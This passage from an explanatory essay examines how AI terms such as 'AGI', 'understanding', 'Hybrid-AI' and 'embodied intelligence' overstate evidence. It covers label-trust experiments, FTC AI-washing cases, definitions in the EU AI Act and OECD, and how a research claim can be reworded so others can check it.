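Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but has also said that it is "sort of" here. Walsh agrees that it is a marketing term but doubts that it is irrelevant to OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Siegler also thinks Brockman was using a marketing term to his company's advantage. Johnson does not think Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by, though by the same reasoning nobody could show that it has failed.

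Aguilera Briones opposes waiting for the word to fade, because laws and contracts may depend on it, and whoever defines it then decides when they apply. He wants public bodies to ask who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who can revise it. Under the original Microsoft agreement, OpenAI had the right to decide whether AGI had been reached and a great deal to gain from the decision. The 2025 panel addressed OpenAI's right to decide. The fixed term went further, because the licence no longer depended on AGI at all. The two companies needed to know when the licence would end, and a date was easier to check.

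## Wording a claim so that others can check it

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a disputed word with a date, but researchers describing what a new system can do don't have that option. Their words often suggest more than their evidence supports. This can happen even when every number they report is correct.

### Naming a program after a mental ability

Programmers name the parts of a program to remember what each part does. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that his fellow AI researchers chose names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. In a passage quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling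 the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

Suppose a program answers customers' emails. Its main loop compares the words in each email with 20 lists and sends the reply that belongs to the best match. If the programmer names the loop "UNDERSTAND", then "the program understands 90 per cent of emails" sounds like a finding. If the loop has McDermott's name, G0034, the finding is that G0034 picks the right reply for 90 per cent of emails. A reader will then want to know what the emails were like, because "I don't want a refund, I want my parcel" might well match the list for refunds.

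Mitchell found the same habit in public statements. An IBM executive said that the company's Watson program could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". Journalists and the public may not know that Watson doesn't read as people do. Mitchell grants that IBM's scientists know this, so the wording could be defended as shorthand, but she thinks such shorthand can also affect how experts see their own systems. That is plausible but harder to test.

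She also objects to the word "learning", because a person who has learned something can usually apply it elsewhere, and machines often couldn't. That was a fair description of most systems in 2021. It fits current models less well, since some can work out the rules of games they have never played.

### One term with two meanings

Engineers use "Hybrid-AI" for a program that combines symbolic AI, which reasons from facts and rules, with a method such as a neural network. Prahl and Li (2025), in *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, found that many projects in health care, education and city government instead use it for a neural network with a human operator. Suppose a study shows that adding medical rules to a neural network halves its errors, and a hospital then buys a "Hybrid-AI" product in which a doctor approves the suggestions of an ordinary neural network. The study is not evidence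 for this product, because the product has no added rules.

Prahl and Li want researchers to be precise about the term, but they use it in two ways in their introduction. They first give the engineers' meaning, and later apply the term to "architectures or teams" that also involve human thinking.

The phrase "physical intelligence" can lead to the same mistake. Sitti argues that physical intelligence matters more as machines shrink, but that argument is about materials and shapes, so it doesn't support a company that uses the phrase for a large model controlling a rigid arm. A term's meaning can also change between an article's text and its title. Readers who knew only the everyday sense of "sentience" understood it that way in the title of the Pong paper.

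### From one task to ability in general

Mitchell notes that people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, that IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and that the language model GPT-3 was described as a step toward general intelligence. Such reasoning assumes that every improvement, however narrow, lies on a single path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

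The claim that GPT-3 was "a first step" has held up better than the other two, since later models of the same kind write software and prove theorems. But nobody could have told from GPT-3's results alone whether its approach would lead to further progress or stall. OpenAI's critics could have checked a prediction that named a harder task, a method and a date.

The name of a test can also lead people to claim more than its results show. Mitchell lists benchmarks called "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", on which programs had outscored people, typically paid online workers. A news outlet then reported in a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of these skills, and programs could sometimes use shortcuts. For example, if the answer to 70 per cent of the yes-or-no questions containing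 the word "never" is "no", a program can get 70 per cent of those questions right by always answering "no", without looking at the passage.

### A word that appears only in the title

Brock gives *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution* (2022), by Zhiquan Wang, Benes and colleagues, as an example of using "embodied" and "intelligence" as decoration. Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation, is a different researcher.

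The article describes a way to improve the proportions of simulated creatures. A user supplies a body made of rounded cylinders, and a neural network learns to make it walk. An evolutionary search then adjusts the body's lengths, thicknesses and joints over many generations. In each generation, one network learns to control all 150 variants.

The title has some basis, since the controller is a neural network and Gupta and colleagues had already used "embodied intelligence" in the title of a paper on a similar experiment. But they tested whether a body helped an agent learn new tasks, whereas these creatures only have to walk forward on flat ground. The article doesn't claim that a better walker is more intelligent. Someone who counts research on embodied intelligence by searching titles would still include it.

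### How labels change people's judgement

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments on how people respond to such names. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated how capable they thought the thing it named was, from 1 to 5. In the second, 622 people read about a system or a human manager doing one of two tasks: judging employees by their recorded phone calls or assigning maintenance work in a factory. Within each task, only the name of the decision-maker varied. Participants rated their trust in the decision-maker from 1 to 7.

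| Name | Capability (of 5) | Trust to judge employees (of 7) | Trust to assign work (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | not rated | 4.61 | 5.38 |

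People thought "artificial intelligence" was more capable than an "algorithm", by about half a standard deviation, but they trusted it less to judge employees. For that task, they trusted "artificial intelligence" 1.19 points less than a "sophisticated statistical model". This is about 0.97 standard deviations, which is large for a change of name. For assigning work, they trusted "artificial intelligence" 0.34 points more than a "sophisticated statistical model".

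The task affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for judging people. The name made no significant difference when Langer and colleagues asked whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather. Each trust average comes from fewer than 50 people, most of them in Britain, who answered before chatbots became common, so the exact figures may have changed.

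Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whole descriptions instead of single names. They invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two tutoring programs, and described each product in two ways, once in human terms and once without them. Each of 954 people saw every pair, with one product described in human terms and the other plainly, and chose which they would trust or which would give better results. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product described in human terms.

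There were exceptions, such as the descriptions in the first of the two studies that used words for thinking, like "know" or "decide". When people chose for themselves, they preferred the human-like version of these in 363 of 642 choices (57 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference). Inie and colleagues concluded that the combination of product and wording mattered more than human-like language in general.

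A longer list of functions doesn't necessarily make an assistant seem more intelligent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant with either one function or three. Those who saw three thought it could do more kinds of things, but didn't reliably rate it as more intelligent or more trustworthy.

Believing that an AI is helping can affect people even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told participants that an AI would watch them by webcam and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. The participants rated their own performance higher, but made about as many errors as people without the supposed help. In a later experiment, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), people with a fake AI performed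 better and responded faster, even after researchers told them to expect poor results. A company that asks customers whether its AI helped them may therefore be measuring the customers' expectations.

These experiments only partly support the fear that human-like words make people trust machines too much. But they mostly measured trust, and someone can believe that a program understands them and still not want it to judge their work. McDermott was worried about this kind of belief. Langer and colleagues found that people ascribed more human qualities, such as intentions and beliefs, to "artificial intelligence" than to a "computer" (2.39 versus 1.65 out of 5).

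### Companies that overstated their AI

In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that enforcement hasn't softened since. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases by May 2026 in which the FTC accused companies of making misleading claims about AI. Seven of the latest eight cases concerned claims made to other businesses.

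Workado sold a program for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, Workado advertised the program as 98 per cent accurate and said it had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to develop it. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the complaint alleged Workado had trained the model only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT text. Independent testers measured an accuracy of 53 per cent on general writing, according to the National Law Review's *Workado Settles FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations AI Accuracy*. Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent. Even if the detector had been 98 per cent accurate on academic abstracts, that would have been weak evidence of its accuracy on blog posts.

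Another company, Air AI, allegedly claimed that its tool could work on its own and let buyers replace staff or avoid hiring (DLA Piper, *FTC's latest AI-washing case*, 2025). In a settlement, the company agreed to stop making deceptive claims about growth and earnings (Mealey's, *FTC, AirAI Entities Reach Agreement Over Misrepresentation Claims*, 2026).

Cox Media Group's claim was the furthest from the facts. It marketed an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through people's devices and target ads at them. IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening* reports that the service collected no voice data and just resold email lists from data brokers. Cox and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, according to the FTC (2026).

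The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. In all three cases, the agency could compare what a company had promised with how the product worked or performed, without having to decide whether the product was intelligent. A vague boast is harder for a regulator to check, and American law generally tolerates such boasts as "puffery". A company that announces a new era of general intelligence may therefore face less legal risk than one that gives an accuracy figure.

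The FTC's final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable" evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard is still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

### The plan for an agreed vocabulary

Kagan and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity with a guide to the terms that builders of intelligent systems dispute most. The guide would be based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately and anonymously, receive a summary of all the answers, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, or to give up a position without embarrassment.

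The plan has these steps:

1. Language models search the literature for existing definitions and draft a starting point.
2. Participants answer a survey with open questions about a chosen list of terms.
3. The organisers group similar answers and send them back for comment.
4. They repeat this until enough people agree.
5. If agreement on a term fails, a weighted majority vote settles it.

The guide would also separate "empirical" uses of a word, which refer to something researchers can measure, such as learning, from "nominally qualitative" uses, which refer to something they can't yet measure, such as what an experience feels like. Authors could then mark which use they intend. I think this is the most practical part of the plan, because it would help even if nobody agreed on the definitions. If the Pong paper had marked its use of "sentience", readers would have known straight away whether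 the word referred to something measurable.

Other parts look weaker. Kagan and colleagues want language models to write the first draft so that no single person's view biases it, but a model trained on the literature will tend to repeat its most common usage. They don't specify how much agreement is enough, or who would get more weight in the vote. A vote can also show what most participants prefer without making the definition more useful for distinguishing between systems.

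The 2024 paper set out a procedure and invited people to join, but it contained no finished definitions and no date for the guide. Sixteen months later, in October 2025, Prahl and Li still described a "babel of terms" at robotics and AI conferences. They had found three papers on animals or animal-inspired methods that used three different labels, including "cyborg insects" for beetles steered with small lights and "biohybrid" for jellyfish with electronics attached.

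### Laws that define AI without defining intelligence

Lawmakers needed a definition of AI before researchers had agreed on one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same one. Both define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. Systems may vary in autonomy, and some adapt after release.

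Neither definition mentions intelligence or a comparison with people, and both make adaptation after release optional. A language model with fixed parameters therefore meets both, though it is unclear whether it would count as intelligent under Wang's definition. Even a simple program that learned to detect junk email meets them.

The Act's definition depends mostly on the word "infers". Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out operations by rules that people wrote, which seems to rule out the fan controller with its two fuzzy rules. But the same text includes programs that infer from knowledge somebody has encoded, as classic expert systems do. A program that diagnoses engine faults from a mechanic's rules could be included or excluded, depending on whether a lawyer describes it as following rules or drawing conclusions.

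The definitions cover more than the name "AI" suggests. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission counts biological systems as "machine-based" if they provide computational capacity. A neuron culture on a chip might therefore count as machine-based, and whether it computes could one day matter in court.

These definitions suit their purpose of deciding which products the rules apply to. The Act then imposes stricter duties on some uses, such as selecting job applicants, than on others. A company can truthfully say that its product is an AI system under European law, but customers can't infer from this how well the product works.

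### The case for several definitions

Wang describes a common view among researchers that science doesn't need settled terms at the start. He notes that physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually. New theories also often give old words new meanings, so fixing every definition now could hinder a better idea.

Chemists have kept several definitions of "acid". In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius defined an acid as a substance that releases hydrogen ions in water. In 1923 Gilbert Lewis defined it as a substance that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid by Lewis's definition, though it contains no hydrogen. Having several definitions rarely confuses anyone, because chemists say "Lewis acid" when they mean Lewis's definition.

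Some AI researchers also see the variety as an advantage. Wang quotes two presidents of the main American AI association. In 1998 Randall Davis described AI as the study of a space of possible intelligences, while in 2006 Ronald Brachman worried that the field was breaking apart. Even Brock, who wants a unified science of intelligence, admits that cognitive science and intelligence research have worked productively side by side without agreeing on how "cognition" differs from "intelligence".

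Wang thinks everyone working on AI should choose a definition of intelligence, even though there is no agreed one. Anyone who builds an AI system has a working definition, even if it shows only in what they try to build and how they test it. If members of a team have different definitions, their design decisions may conflict in ways that no technical fix can resolve. For example, one programmer might reward a robot for finishing a job quickly, while another wants it to spend time exploring so that it can learn.

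Kagan and colleagues reply that defining every ambiguous word in every paper is impractical and would burden readers with a new glossary each time. They are right about the burden, but an author can define one or two disputed words in a sentence, and the chemists' solution adds only one word. Prahl and Li similarly ask authors writing about hybrid systems to specify which sense they mean, whether the human or the machine takes the lead, and how closely the two are connected. I would use the chemists' solution for "intelligence". A shared definition is more worthwhile for "sentience", because people outside the field may have to decide how to treat whatever the word covers.

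### Rewriting one sentence

Nobody could check the claim "Scientists have evolved robots with 61 per cent more embodied intelligence." A press officer might write it knowing only the title of Wang and colleagues' article and one of its results. The article contains nearly everything needed to write a version that others can check.

| What to state | In this case |
|---|---|
| Meaning used | How well a body and its controller walk, scored for speed, steady posture and low effort |
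| System boundary | A simulated body and the neural network that controls it; no physical robot |
| Task | Walking forward on flat ground |
| Training data | No recordings; the network learned from its own simulated attempts |
| Resources | One graphics card, for about 10 minutes at first and then about a minute per generation |
| Comparison group | The original body with its own trained controller |

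A checkable version could read:

> We use "embodied intelligence" to mean only how well a simulated body and its controller walk forward on flat ground. We let a program change the body's measurements by up to 20 per cent and trained a neural network through simulated attempts. Each generation took about a minute on one graphics card. The evolved body scored 921 for speed, posture and low effort, compared with 572 for the original body with its own trained controller.

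This wording is too long for a headline, but it shows readers that the 61 per cent refers to a combined score, so the creature didn't necessarily walk 61 per cent faster. Including the numbers also lets readers catch mistakes. For example, the article's text says that a simpler creature's score rose to 153 per cent of the original, but the scores under the picture, 489 and 566, work out at 116 per cent.

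Stating the comparison group also shows that some of the improvement could come from extra training rather than better bodies. The original body's controller trained for 500 rounds in the first stage. The evolved bodies started with what that controller had learned and then trained for another 35 rounds in each generation, or 1,050 rounds over 30 generations. Wang and colleagues ended the first stage when the score had stopped rising much, so the extra training may have added little. Giving the original body the same 1,050 extra rounds would test this, and would take about 21 minutes at the speed of the first stage.
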